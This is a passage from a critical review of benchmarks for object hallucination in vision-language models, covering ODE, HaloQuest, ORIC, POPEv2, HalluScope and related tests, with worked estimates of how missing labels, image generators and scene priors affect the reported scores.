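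For questions about states, the five models' average F1 is 55% on Standard pairs, 52% on Long-tail, 47% on Random and 43% on Fictional. F1 also falls between Standard and Fictional pairs for numbers, from 55% to 46%, and for actions, from 45% to 38%. The image generator may have caused some of this decline. If it is asked for a yellow deer and draws a brown one, the picture still passes the detector, which checks only for a deer. A model that correctly calls the deer brown then loses points. Generators make similar errors when asked for hairy frogs, which they draw smooth. Random attributes make such failures more likely, so the failures should mostly affect the Random and Fictional levels.

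### Why familiar pairs may cause more false reports

A strong prior over whole scenes would explain why familiar pairs produce more false reports. ODE also chooses its absent objects by co-occurrence, so questions about a table and chairs probably contain more tempting false answers than questions about a table and a whale. The captions show the same tendency, even though nobody suggests an object to the model. Cog is about twice as high for Standard and Long-tail pairs as for Random and Fictional ones, so captions for pairs that have appeared together before mention more of the expected but supposedly absent objects.

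Wang and colleagues found signs of this with AMBER's photographs. When a picture showed people, or a model wrongly reported them, the other objects that models invented were often boats, backpacks and benches, which all commonly appear with people.

It is less clear why models did worse on Long-tail pairs than on Standard ones. One possible reason is that an object's strongest associate is already in the picture in a Standard pair. If a table is shown with a chair, the chair can't be a false answer, but if the table is shown with a cat in an ordinary indoor scene, a model could easily report a chair that isn't there. Researchers could check this by measuring how strongly each absent object is associated with the pair, then comparing questions with equally strong associations across levels. With so few pairs, the difference could also come from the particular objects selected.

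Screening the pictures with a detector may have made the unusual pairs easier. Generators have more trouble with strange combinations, so more of these pictures probably failed the check, and the ones that passed may be especially clear. Tu and colleagues don't report how many pictures they discarded at each level.

### Objects that the labels leave out

Scores for invented objects are much worse on ODE than on AMBER. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR rises from 7.7% on AMBER to 38.9% on ODE's Standard pairs, and CogVLM's rises from 4.0% to 51.9%. The share of CogVLM's captions that contain a hallucination rises from 16.1% to 89.1%. It would be surprising if models that describe photographs fairly well invented this many objects in pictures of common pairs.

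Missing labels could account for much of the increase. AMBER's annotators labelled everything they could see. ODE's correct answers come from the prompt, which normally names two objects, and the detector only confirms that these are present. Tu and colleagues state that their list includes all the objects in the pictures, but they describe no search for things that the generator added. If the generator puts the dog and frisbee on grass, a caption that mentions all three is true, but it would still score 1/3 on CHAIR and count as containing a hallucination.

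LLaVA-1.5's scores on Standard pairs show how little it takes. If every picture has two labelled objects, a Cover of 77.7% means that the average caption mentions about 1.55 of them. A CHAIR of 38.9% then implies about 2.54 mentioned objects in total:

unlabelled objects per caption ≈ 1.55 ÷ (1 − 0.389) − 1.55 ≈ 1

One object per caption that is in the image but unlabelled, such as grass, a floor or the sky, would be enough to produce the whole score. Only about a fifth of the objects counted as false were on the list of targets (8.6 ÷ 38.9), compared with about half on AMBER (3.7 ÷ 7.7). This is consistent with many of the others being ordinary background, though ODE's lists of targets may also be less complete than AMBER's.

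The yes-or-no questions may have the same fault. ODE picks objects that often accompany the pair and marks them as absent, but an image generator has learned the same associations and may well draw those objects anyway. If it drew grass under the dog, a model that correctly answered "yes" about the grass would be given a false positive. This should happen most with pairs that share many associated objects, so it could also explain why common pairs appear to cause more hallucinations than Fictional ones. Neuhaus and Hein found a similar pattern in POPE, where wrong "absent" labels were more frequent for objects that usually belong in the scene.

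ODE's high hallucination rates are weak evidence about the models until someone labels the pictures more completely. The comparison between levels is also uncertain, because missing labels would produce nearly the same result as a model's tendency to report objects that usually appear in a scene. Two people could settle much of this by labelling everything in a few hundred of the pictures.

### Changing the image generator

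The main results use pictures from FLUX.1-dev. Tu and colleagues repeated the object-existence questions for the Long-tail level with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator. The table shows both sets of results in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, FLUX | Accuracy, Stable Diffusion | False-positive rate, FLUX | False-positive rate, Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.3 | 94.3 | 67.1 | 12.7 |
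| CogVLM | 41.4 | 92.8 | 84.4 | 17.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 51.5 | 72.1 | 69.6 | 43.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 38.1 | 66.1 | 92.1 | 79.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 63.4 | 66.7 | 51.2 | 11.5 |

(The MiniGPT-4 figures for FLUX come from the full table. In the comparison of generators, Tu and colleagues seem to have entered its Fictional scores by mistake.)

LLaVA-1.5 gained 43 points in accuracy. On FLUX pictures, its accuracy differed by at most about 23 points between levels, from 51.3% on Long-tail pairs to 74.7% on Random ones. Tu and colleagues attribute the 43-point gain to differences in how well models understand various concepts, but the two sets compared are supposed to represent the same level of co-occurrence.

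The generator isn't the only thing that changed. Accuracy, precision and recall together reveal N, the share of questions that concern absent objects:

accuracy = 1 − N × (1 − 2 × recall + recall ÷ precision)

For LLaVA-1.5, N is about 67% with FLUX and about 41% with Stable Diffusion. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore improve from 33% to 59%. The mix of questions doesn't directly affect the false-positive rate, which still fell by 54 points for LLaVA-1.5. But the Stable Diffusion set may also contain different pairs or easier absent objects, since Tu and colleagues present it as an example of updating the test with new content.

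MiniGPT-4 shows why a low false-positive rate isn't enough. Its rate fell to 11.5%, but it also wrongly answered "no" about nearly half of the objects present in the Stable Diffusion pictures.

If the objects and questions were similar, missing labels could explain the large changes in the other models. FLUX may draw fuller and more realistic backgrounds, which would contain more of the objects that ODE marks as absent. Alternatively, the pictures themselves may mislead models. *AIGCs Confuse AI Too* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which shares a co-author, Sang, with ODE, investigated hallucinations caused by synthetic images. A proper comparison would give both generators the same prompts, have people check what each picture contains, and then ask the models the same questions.

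### Whether models had seen the test

Tu and colleagues generate new pictures mainly to avoid test-set contamination. They compared three sets of pictures with similar content: COCO images from POPE, recent images from the internet, and pictures generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Models did best on the COCO images and scored similarly on the other two sets. The researchers conclude that earlier training may have inflated the COCO scores and that generated pictures are a reasonable substitute for new photographs.

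The comparison is consistent with contamination but doesn't establish it. Many models train on other COCO images, so they may do well on COCO's picture style and object list even if they never saw the test images. Testing a model on COCO images it trained on and others it didn't would separate these explanations. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that internet pictures and generated pictures don't have exactly the same content. Familiarity also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since POPEv2, a later case, includes training images that provoke errors.

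The test of generated pictures also used the older generator, Stable Diffusion, so the close agreement between its pictures and internet photographs gives little assurance about the FLUX pictures in the main results, on which models did much worse. The researchers also generated synthetic versions of 1,004 natural images and found that CLIP's features for the two sets largely overlapped. This overlap suggests that the pictures are broadly similar, but it can't show whether their labels are complete.

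The drop from AMBER to ODE is even weaker evidence of contamination. For AMBER, Wang and colleagues chose unlabelled test images and Unsplash photographs to avoid pictures that models had trained on. The size of the drop also depends on whose AMBER results are used. Tu and colleagues report that MiniGPT-4's recall was 96.9% on AMBER's questions about absent objects and 48.0% on ODE's Standard pairs, but Wang and colleagues had measured only 66.7% on AMBER. CogVLM scored 26.2% on Standard pairs, which is slightly better than the AMBER score Tu and colleagues report (20.9%) but 47 points worse than the one Wang and colleagues report (73.3%). Different model versions or settings could explain the gaps between the two teams' AMBER results, but those gaps are as large as the effects that Tu and colleagues attribute to contamination.

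A more recent test changes existing questions instead of drawing new pairs. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from 2,170 questions and adds irrelevant text, distracting backgrounds or extra images. Models hallucinated more on the altered versions, but the average prompt became about 17 times as long, so the task was harder even for a model that had never seen the originals. On the unaltered questions about object existence, Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated more often than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B (14.0% compared with 9.5%). The test doesn't vary how often objects appear together, so it can't confirm or contradict the pattern across ODE's levels.

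### Training on ODE's pictures

Tu and colleagues also trained LLaVA further on ODE examples it had got wrong, then tested it on AMBER. The share of captions with a hallucination fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, and CHAIR fell from 8.1% to 6.5%. Cover fell by only one point, from 51.4% to 50.4%, so the captions didn't leave out much more than before.

The yes-or-no results look better than they are. Recall on questions about object existence rose from 71.0% to 96.0%, but every one of those questions concerns an absent object, so a stronger tendency to answer "no" would be enough. The attribute questions, about half of which have "yes" as the right answer, suggest that this is what happened. Recall rose from 50.7% to 90.7%, while F1 rose only from 64.8% to 68.0%. Those two figures determine the new precision:

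precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 68.0 × 90.7 ÷ (181.4 − 68.0) ≈ 54%

Precision was 89.8% before the training. The retrained model must have answered "no" to about 83% of the attribute questions and fallen in accuracy from 72.5% to about 57%. A model that always answered "no" would have an F1 of about 67%, nearly the same as the retrained model's. Tu and colleagues report only recall and F1 for this experiment, which makes the drop in performance hard to notice.

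The researchers also compared training on 800 examples from each level. Standard pairs helped most, and Long-tail pairs helped less than Random ones. They suggest that common pairs contain regular patterns that are easy to learn. Another explanation is that the Standard pairs were most similar to the test images, since AMBER's photographs mostly show ordinary scenes. Testing the retrained models on new Fictional pairs would show whether training on unusual combinations helps with other unusual ones.

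## Objects in the wrong setting: HaloQuest and ORIC

ODE makes scenes unusual by pairing objects that seldom appear together. A scene can also be surprising because an object is in an unlikely place, such as a train in an office, or because an expected object is missing. HaloQuest and ORIC both test models on such scenes. HaloQuest combines strange pictures with misleading questions, while ORIC uses plain questions about ordinary photographs and makes them hard through the choice of which object to ask about.

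### Strange pictures and misleading questions

*HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) contains 7,748 questions about 3,157 pictures, with 608 of the questions kept for testing and the rest used for training. Some of the pictures are real and come from Open Images. Others were generated with Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, and the researchers found them by searching online galleries for combinations of a subject and an attribute. Annotators kept pictures that were interesting or unusual but still easy to understand, such as a dog in a costume made of newspaper.

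The questions are of three kinds:

- A false-premise question takes for granted something that the picture contradicts. One example asks for the colour of the lion in a picture of giraffes and birds on the savanna.
- A question with insufficient context asks for something the picture can't settle, such as the name of an unremarkable building.
- A visually challenging question has a clear answer that depends on a small detail, such as the position of a cat's paw.

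For each picture, crowd workers wrote one unanswerable question and one question about a subtle detail. They were advised to ask about absent things that were "relevant to the scene" or likely to appear in similar pictures, so many false premises name an object that would plausibly fit the scene. Language models wrote more questions, using statements about the pictures that people had marked as true or false. The researchers then tested strong models on the questions and removed or rewrote those that were too easy.

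### Scoring answers in free text

Models answer HaloQuest's questions in their own words, and a Gemini model judges the answers. The Gemini model receives the question, the answer and several acceptable reference answers. It states the main point of the answer and of the references in one sentence each, then decides whether they agree. Its decisions matched human raters' 95.3% of the time, compared with 93.4% when it had only a simple instruction.

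The standard for a correct answer is strict. For example, a model is shown a picture without a bee and asked, "Is the bee perched on the petals of the flower?" Under the simple version of the judge's instructions, "yes", "no" and "nothing" are all wrong in such cases, because each suggests that the object is there. But "no" is literally true, and a model that gives this answer may not have hallucinated a bee.

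The table shows the percentage of answers that human raters accepted for some of the 16 models. These results are out of date, as the newest models in the table are from 2024.

| Model | All | Generated pictures | Real pictures | False premise | Insufficient context | Visually challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-13B | 10.9 | 12.3 | 8.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 30.6 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 18.7 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 16.2 | 36.4 | 10.4 |
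| InstructBLIP-12B | 25.5 | 28.4 | 20.3 | 28.4 | 6.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4 | 62.9 | 64.3 | 60.6 | 64.7 | 80.6 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o | 68.1 | 68.8 | 66.9 | 68.5 | 80.6 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.1 | 74.7 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 91.0 | 57.3 |

The last three models answered only the questions about pictures without people, which, judging by their percentages, were about 350 of the 608. Their scores are therefore not strictly comparable with the others', and four-point differences between their results on generated and real pictures could be due to chance.

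Fourteen of the 16 models did better on generated pictures than on real ones, even though the generated pictures are stranger. When Wang, Bingham and colleagues mapped the pictures by their CLIP features, the real ones overlapped with those in VQA v2, a standard set of questions about photographs, while the generated ones lay elsewhere. But the two groups come with different questions, so the higher scores on generated pictures don't show that strangeness helps.

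Models' scores on generated and real pictures had a correlation of 0.97. This is partly due to the large gap between the three commercial models and the rest, but the correlation is still about 0.92 among the other 13. Models therefore rank in much the same order on generated pictures as on real ones, at least when people have checked that the generated pictures make sense.

### Training on HaloQuest

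The researchers also trained four models further, once on VQA v2 alone and once on VQA v2 and HaloQuest together. Adding HaloQuest raised the share of accepted answers by 16 to 23 points. BLIP2's share, for example, rose from 11.2% to 33.9%. Scores on VQA v2 stayed the same or rose by less than a point.

The four models' improvement on false premises doesn't seem to come mainly from rejecting every question, because they also did better than their original versions on visually challenging questions, which have real answers. MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions, applied to a different set of images, also rose from 63% to 69%. However, HaloQuest's training and test questions came from the same process, so some of the improvement on HaloQuest may come from familiarity with its style of question.

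### How much the wording matters

HaloQuest doesn't pair questions about the same object with and without a false premise, so its scores can't show whether a model failed because the picture was surprising or because the question was a trick. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating these causes by testing ten newer models on 258 ordinary COCO photographs. One photograph, for example, shows a newspaper but no magazine. The table gives accuracy on four kinds of question, averaged over the ten models and versions of five of them that write out their reasoning before answering.

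| Question | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is a present object in the image? | newspaper | 97 |
| Is an absent look-alike in the image? | magazine | 78 |
| A question that assumes an unrelated absent object | position of a television | 73 |
| A question that assumes an absent look-alike | position of a magazine | 44 |

Changing the question from "Is there a magazine?" to one that assumes there is a magazine lowered the score by 34 points, although the photographs were the same and weren't chosen for being strange. So a question's wording can cause many false answers even when nothing in the scene is surprising. The test has no plain question about the unrelated object, so it doesn't show whether a false premise lowers the score less when there is no look-alike.

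Reasoning made the problem worse. On the last kind of question, the five models with both reasoning and non-reasoning versions averaged 61% accuracy without reasoning and 40% with it. Qwen3.5-Plus fell from 75% to 37%. It had the highest score without reasoning, but it was also used to choose the look-alikes for the test, and another Qwen model judged the answers.

HaloQuest remains in use. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) combines its questions with answerable ones and reports that models without special training still have difficulty declining the parts they should not answer.

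### How ORIC chooses its objects

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) avoids false premises by asking plain questions about COCO photographs, such as "Is there a train in the image?" It uses two methods to choose the object.

To find objects that are present but unexpected, the method works as follows:

1. It measures how much of the photograph each labelled object covers. The larger half of the objects serve as the setting and the smaller half as candidates.
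2. It gives GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, without the photograph, and asks about each candidate in turn.
3. It keeps the candidates for which GPT-5 answers "no" and picks some of them at random. In one example, these are an apple, a banana and an orange.

To find objects that are absent but expected, it uses CLIP:

1. It finds the photograph that most resembles the first one.
2. It scores how well this second photograph matches sentences of the form "an image contains" followed by the name of an absent object.
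3. It keeps the names with the highest scores. In one example, an oven scores 57.5, a microwave 21.8 and a spoon 16.3.

The benchmark has 1,000 photographs, with 1,000 questions about present objects and 1,000 about absent ones. The researchers tested 18 vision-language models with four wordings of each question. They also tested two object detectors.

### One expectation, two errors

In an example from the ORIC paper, GPT-5 finds the computer mouse in a photograph of an office but misses a train. If the mouse were absent, the model might still report one. Most offices have a mouse, and that prior could outweigh weak evidence, as with the missing table in the picnic example.

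If only one office photograph in about 1,000 shows a train, the prior odds of a train are roughly 1 to 1,000. Even if the visual evidence is 100 times as likely with a train as without one, the odds are still 10 to 1 against a train. The model therefore answers "no" about a train in plain view, so the same knowledge of offices has produced both errors.

Strictly speaking, only the invented mouse is a hallucination. Answering "no" about the train is wrong, but it adds nothing to the scene. The difference is clearer in a caption, which would be incomplete without the train but false if it mentioned a mouse. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these two errors.

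Most models did much worse on ORIC than on POPE. GPT-5's F1, averaged over "yes" and "no" answers, fell from 88.6 to 78.6. Qwen3-VL-8B, the best model on ORIC, fell from 88.0 to 79.6, and Emu3 from 86.7 to 64.8. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" every time on both tests. A fault in the set-up probably caused this, since the model recognised 98% of the objects that were present in PVFH-Bench.

Another experiment is more useful because it counts the two errors separately. It compares objects selected by ORIC with objects picked at random. The table gives error rates in percent.

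| Model | Missed, random present object | Missed, unexpected present object | Reported, random absent object | Reported, expected absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.5 | 28.1 | 3.9 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.1 | 25.7 | 2.9 | 16.1 |
| InternVL3-9B | 19.1 | 31.2 | 2.2 | 18.3 |
| Emu3 | 32.8 | 51.3 | 2.7 | 18.8 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 4.5 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 47.0 |

All the models missed objects at least 50% more often when the objects were unexpected in the scene, and hallucinated absent objects at least three times as often when those objects would have suited it. For the vision-language models, misses were still more common than hallucinations.

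### Poorer sight or a different threshold

Psychologists have long studied the same effect in people. *The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes* describes an experiment in which people saw each scene for 80 milliseconds, and reports that people generally recognise objects faster and more accurately in a fitting setting. But guessing can produce some of this advantage. *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects* explains that people in an early experiment also reported absent objects more often when those objects suited the scene. Critics argued that the setting had made people more willing to say "yes" but had not helped them see the objects.

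The ORIC results allow a rough version of this check if random present objects stand in for objects that suit their scene. GPT-5 answered "yes" for 82% of suitable objects that were present and 16% of those that were absent, a difference of 66 points. For unsuitable objects, the figures were 72% and 4%, a difference of 68 points. The differences for suitable and unsuitable objects were 67 and 71 points for Qwen3-VL, and 63 and 67 for InternVL3.

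By this measure, the models told present from absent objects about equally well whether or not the objects suited the scene, but how readily they said "yes" changed. A strong prior over scenes would produce this pattern. The comparison is crude, because random objects don't always suit their scene, and the four groups also differ in size and in how closely absent objects resemble something in the picture.

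### Size, look-alikes and weak surprises

ORIC's unexpected objects come from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph, so models might miss them only because they are small. Small objects make up 45% of the objects in ORIC and 28% in POPE. Size does matter for such questions. In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), GPT-5 answered correctly for 74% of objects that filled less than 30% of the picture and 91% of those that filled 30% to 60%.

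Li, Ling and colleagues report recall separately for small, medium and large objects, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of size. If POPE had ORIC's mix of sizes, GPT-5's recall on it would be:

0.448 × 78.2 + 0.412 × 88.5 + 0.140 × 94.3 ≈ 84.7%

Its recall is about 87.7% with POPE's mix of object sizes and 71.7% on ORIC. The mix of sizes thus accounts for about 3 of the 16 points lost. By the same calculation, size accounts for 15% to 22% of the loss across the four models with published figures. These estimates may be too low, because each size group is broad and ORIC's objects could be smaller than POPE's within the same group. The researchers don't compare how much of each object is hidden behind other things.

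GPT-5's instructions ask "can you determine whether" the object is present, so its "no" may just mean that it can't tell. Some of the unexpected objects are also not very surprising. When people checked 150 of these questions, they judged the mismatch to be strong in 82 and borderline in 65, and found errors in the other three. Scoring the strong and borderline cases separately would show whether greater surprise causes more misses.

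The main complication with absent objects is that they may look like something in the photograph. In a small pilot test, the researchers replaced a question about a truck with one about a sheep, in a photograph that showed a cow. A sheep suits the countryside, but it also looks somewhat like a cow. CLIP's scores don't separate suiting the scene from looking like something in it, and they may also be higher for objects that are in the photograph but unlabelled. The large rise in false positives for Grounding DINO, which searches for parts of an image that match a name, suggests that resemblance plays some role. People found errors in only 3 of 150 questions about absent objects, so wrong labels probably explain few of the false positives.

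Neither benchmark reports how well people do on the same questions. People wrote HaloQuest's reference answers and judged the models' answers, but no separate group answered the questions. For ORIC, people answered 200 of the questions, but the paper uses their answers as a second answer key and doesn't score them. Qwen3-VL's F1 against this key was 78.6, close to its score on the full benchmark. Psychology experiments that show people a picture for 80 milliseconds can't substitute for a human score, because models receive the whole picture without a time limit.

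### Changing one thing at a time

*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset, offers a better way to separate these causes. An image generator drew 124 scenes, each with one unexpected object, and then edited a typical object out of each, so every scene tests both errors. The dataset also includes closer views of the unexpected objects. In these views, LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised 68% of the objects and the 13B version 78%, so small size in the full scene can't be the only reason for misses.

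DO-Bench also adds misleading statements to some questions, such as that the user is certain the object is absent. The larger LLaVA model was less robust to these statements than the smaller one, scoring 14.0 out of 100 compared with 21.8, so better visual perception doesn't necessarily make a model harder to mislead. *PhD* (2025) likewise has separate tests for misleading text and for pictures that defy common sense.

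A closer view makes an object larger but also removes some of its setting, so it changes two things at once. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) instead replaces an object in a scene with others that are more or less related to the setting. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2026) did something similar with COCO photographs, producing 97,722 edited images. Researchers could use this approach to show the same train, at the same size, in a station and in an office. They would need to edit both pictures so that the ordinary scene also contained traces of editing.

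### Training on mismatched scenes

Li, Ling and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 ORIC-style questions from other COCO photographs. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and each response received one point for a correct answer and another for following the required format. Training then increased the probability of responses that scored above the average for their question.

The training reduced hallucination more than omission. The model reported 10.2% of the objects that were expected but absent, down from 15.3%, and missed 24.1% of those that were unexpected but present, down from 25.5%. Misses would have increased if the model had simply become more inclined to answer "no".

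F1 on 200 AMBER questions rose from 87.5 to 90.5, but it hardly changed (69.4 to 69.8) on 200 questions about illusions and figures from another benchmark, HallusionBench. The researchers didn't train a second copy of the model in the same way on 600 ordinary questions, so the improvement could come from either the mismatched scenes or practice at yes-or-no questions about COCO photographs.

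## Familiar images that cause more hallucination: POPEv2 and Common-O

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* tests whether models do best on images from their own training data, as they should if unfamiliar inputs were the main cause of hallucination. The test uses POPEv2, a benchmark of such images with one object covered up in each. Models have to answer whether that object is there.

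### Covering up an object

The researchers took 500 random images from COCO's 2017 training set, which developers often use to train vision-language models. In each image they chose an object that filled between 5% and 25% of the picture. If several objects qualified, they chose the type they had used least so far. They covered the object with a black rectangle, and people checked that it was no longer visible. The models then answered the same question, such as "Is there a dog in the image?", about the original and the covered version. The right answer is "yes" for the original and "no" for the covered one.

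The table gives results, in percent, for eight of the eleven models. Recall is measured on the visible objects and the false-positive rate on the covered ones.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4 | 49.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8 | 33.8 |
| InternVL2-8B | 84.8 | 35.8 |
| InternVL2-26B | 87.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4 | 5.8 |
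| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6 | 35.8 |

Nine of the eleven models reported more than a third of the covered objects. The researchers conclude that better vision helps more than a larger language model, because models that adapt to an image's resolution did better than LLaVA-1.5. But all three Qwen2-VL models adapt to resolution, and their false-positive rate rose from 5.8% to 35.8% as model size increased. A larger model may have learned stronger associations, or it may be better at working out what the rectangle hides.

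### Images the model had not seen

All these images come from the training set, so the scores alone don't show that familiarity increases hallucination. For comparison, the researchers prepared more images in the same way from COCO's validation set, which they treat as unseen, and tested LLaVA-1.5 on them. Its F1 was higher on the validation images, which is the basis for the researchers' claim that models hallucinate more on images from their training data.

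The evidence is thin because it covers only LLaVA-1.5. F1 also combines false positives with misses, so a higher F1 doesn't show which of them fell. Chance could also explain a small difference. If both sets had 500 covered images and false-positive rates near 50%, the rates would have to differ by about 6 points to make chance an unlikely explanation.

The model could have memorised the particular photograph and the dog in it, or it could have learned more generally that dogs often appear with leashes. Only memorising the photograph would make the model hallucinate more on seen images than on unseen ones. However, LLaVA-1.5 evidently didn't memorise its training images very faithfully, since almost none of the objects it hallucinated when captioning them again appeared in the captions it was trained on.

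### What the black rectangle adds

A photograph with a black rectangle is an unusual input, so POPEv2 may partly measure how models react to strange pictures. However, the seen and unseen images both contain rectangles, so the rectangles alone can't explain why LLaVA-1.5 did worse on the seen images. They could still explain many of the errors in both sets.

The rectangle also hides the object without removing it from the scene. If a leash runs from someone's hand into the rectangle, a dog is a reasonable guess, and a model that has to answer "yes" or "no" may be giving that guess. A useful control would be to put a same-sized rectangle over background and ask about an unrelated object. If false positives also rose there, the rectangle would be causing errors regardless of what it covered. Another option is to compare pictures before and after removing an object, as the BEAF benchmark does,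 according to *CFCamo* (2026).

A tendency to agree with the question can't explain every such error. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, masked objects in COCO images until a detector no longer found them. They then had several models describe each image ten times, using prompts that didn't name the object. Their benchmark consists of about 800 images for which every model mentioned the masked object in at least five descriptions. Typical errors were mentioning a sink in a kitchen or a train on a railway. The benchmark shows that models repeat these errors, but it can't measure how common they are because it includes only images that caused them.

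### Likely objects in unaltered photographs

In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) present HalluScope, a benchmark that uses unaltered COCO photographs, without the rectangle, and asks about objects that are absent but likely. They selected these objects by pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure that Qu and Xie applied to words in captions. Here PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between the number of photographs that show two objects together and the number expected by chance.

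Suppose that 200 of 10,000 photographs show a baseball bat, 300 show a baseball cap and 120 show both. If bats and caps appeared independently, we would expect both in 200 × 300 ÷ 10,000, or 6, photographs. With natural logarithms, the PMI is ln(120 ÷ 6) = ln 20, or about 3.0. If 5,000 photographs show a person and 290 of them also show a cap, the number expected by chance is 150, so the PMI is only ln(290 ÷ 150), or about 0.7.

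Khayatan and colleagues find a likely object for a photograph by adding up each candidate's PMI with all the objects present, counting negative values as zero. In the invented example, a cap would score 3.7 for a photograph of a person with a bat. They then take the highest-scoring candidate that their automatic checks find absent. For one real photograph of a baseball game, this was a baseball cap, and the randomly chosen absent object was a statue.

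PMI is known to overrate rare objects. An object that appears in only one of the 10,000 photographs, alongside a bat, has a PMI of ln(1 ÷ 0.02), or about 3.9, which is higher than the cap's. This may be why the ten best candidates for the baseball game also included a wristlet and a power outlet. Some of the "likely" objects may therefore be rare ones that happened to appear once with an object from the scene.

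The table shows accuracy in percent for objects that come from COCO's labels.

| Model | Present | Random absent | Likely absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 |

On average, the models falsely reported 7% of the random absent objects and 30% of the likely ones. LLaVA-1.5 falsely reported 45% of the likely objects, close to its 51% on POPEv2. The two tests use different objects and photographs, but the similar rates suggest that POPEv2's high rate doesn't depend on black rectangles. Accuracy fell further when a question assumed that the likely object was there, for example by asking which logo appears on the cap.

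The automatic checks make the comparison between models less reliable. They used Qwen2-VL-7B to help decide which objects were absent, so the test tends to leave out objects that this model would have falsely reported. This partly explains its lead on likely objects. The checks could also miss an object that is present, such as a cap in the crowd, and a model that correctly reported it would lose a point. In POPE, these label errors were more common for objects that suit the scene.

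In a second set, a detector supplied a wider range of objects with more specific names. All five models falsely reported random absent objects more often on this set, 11% of the time on average compared with 7%. This agrees with DASH, which found more false positives for rare objects, but more specific names also make near-synonyms such as "handbag" and "shopping bag" more likely.

### Where the association takes effect

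The POPEv2 researchers also looked for where in LLaVA-1.5-7B the false "yes" arises. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activity whether an ordinary photograph contains a dog, then tested them on 177 photographs in which they had covered the dog. Even a probe on the last layer's image tokens was right about 168 of them, while the model itself answered only 143 correctly. The researchers conclude that the model's internal activity encodes the dog's absence, but that this information is lost in the language-modelling head, the final step that turns internal activity into word probabilities.

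The gap may have other causes. The right answer was "no" for all 177 photographs, so a probe that leaned towards "no" would have scored well. Each probe also averaged activity over many tokens, whereas the head receives only the last token's activity, so the information could have been lost before it reached the head. Dogs were an easy case, since LLaVA reported 19% of the covered dogs but 51% of the covered objects across POPEv2.

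The researchers' unlearning method, Obliviate, retrains only the head, which holds about 2% of the model's parameters:

1. The model captions images from its training data again.
2. A program compares these captions with the original ones and finds the invented objects.
3. It cuts out the passage that introduces each invented object, such as "the room also contains a" and the object's name.
4. Training makes these passages less probable and correct text more probable.

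The last step minimises this quantity, where α sets the strength of the unlearning:

loss = −log P(correct text) + α × log P(invented passages)

The table shows percentages before and after unlearning. The new recall figures follow from the published false-positive rates and shares of "yes" answers. The last column comes from a separate captioning test.

| Model | False-positive rate | Recall | Captions with an invented object |
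|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0 → 15.8 | 95.4 → 82.0 | 46.7 → 34.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 33.8 → 20.0 | 92.8 → 85.8 | 17.7 → 16.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 5.8 → 8.4 | 88.4 → 92.2 | 18.0 → 16.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.8 → 9.6 | 94.6 → 85.0 | 15.4 → 15.2 |

The training included no covered images, so practice with black rectangles can't explain the lower false-positive rates. But LLaVA-1.5 also missed about four times as many visible objects as before, which suggests that its threshold for answering "yes" had risen. A standard model from psychology, which assumes that the evidence for present and absent objects has bell-shaped distributions of equal width, gives a rough estimate of this effect. If only the threshold had changed, lowering recall to 82% would have lowered the false-positive rate to about 23%. The actual rate was 15.8%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the higher threshold,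 and a smaller part from better discrimination between present and absent objects.

Obliviate's success shows that changing the last step is enough to prevent many false answers, but not that the fault began there, because a later step can compensate for an earlier error. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) instead treats hallucination as partly rooted in the visual features and corrects the model's internal activity. Captions give another reason to doubt that the fault began in the last step. After unlearning, Qwen2-VL-72B reported far fewer covered objects, but its captions contained invented objects almost as often as before.

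### Everyday objects in two pictures

Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *What's in Common?*, used images that were new to the models but showed familiar things such as mugs, pens and spoons. Their benchmark, Common-O, has 10,586 examples, each with two pictures of three to seven objects. The researchers took 45% of the pictures with their phones and made the rest with a video-game engine. A model receives a list of options and must select every object that appears in both pictures. Any wrong or missing choice makes the whole answer wrong. For comparison, the models also answered yes-or-no questions about single pictures. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the thirteen models, all from 2025 or earlier.

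| Model | One picture | Two pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.3 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4o | 77.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 70.3 | 24.2 |
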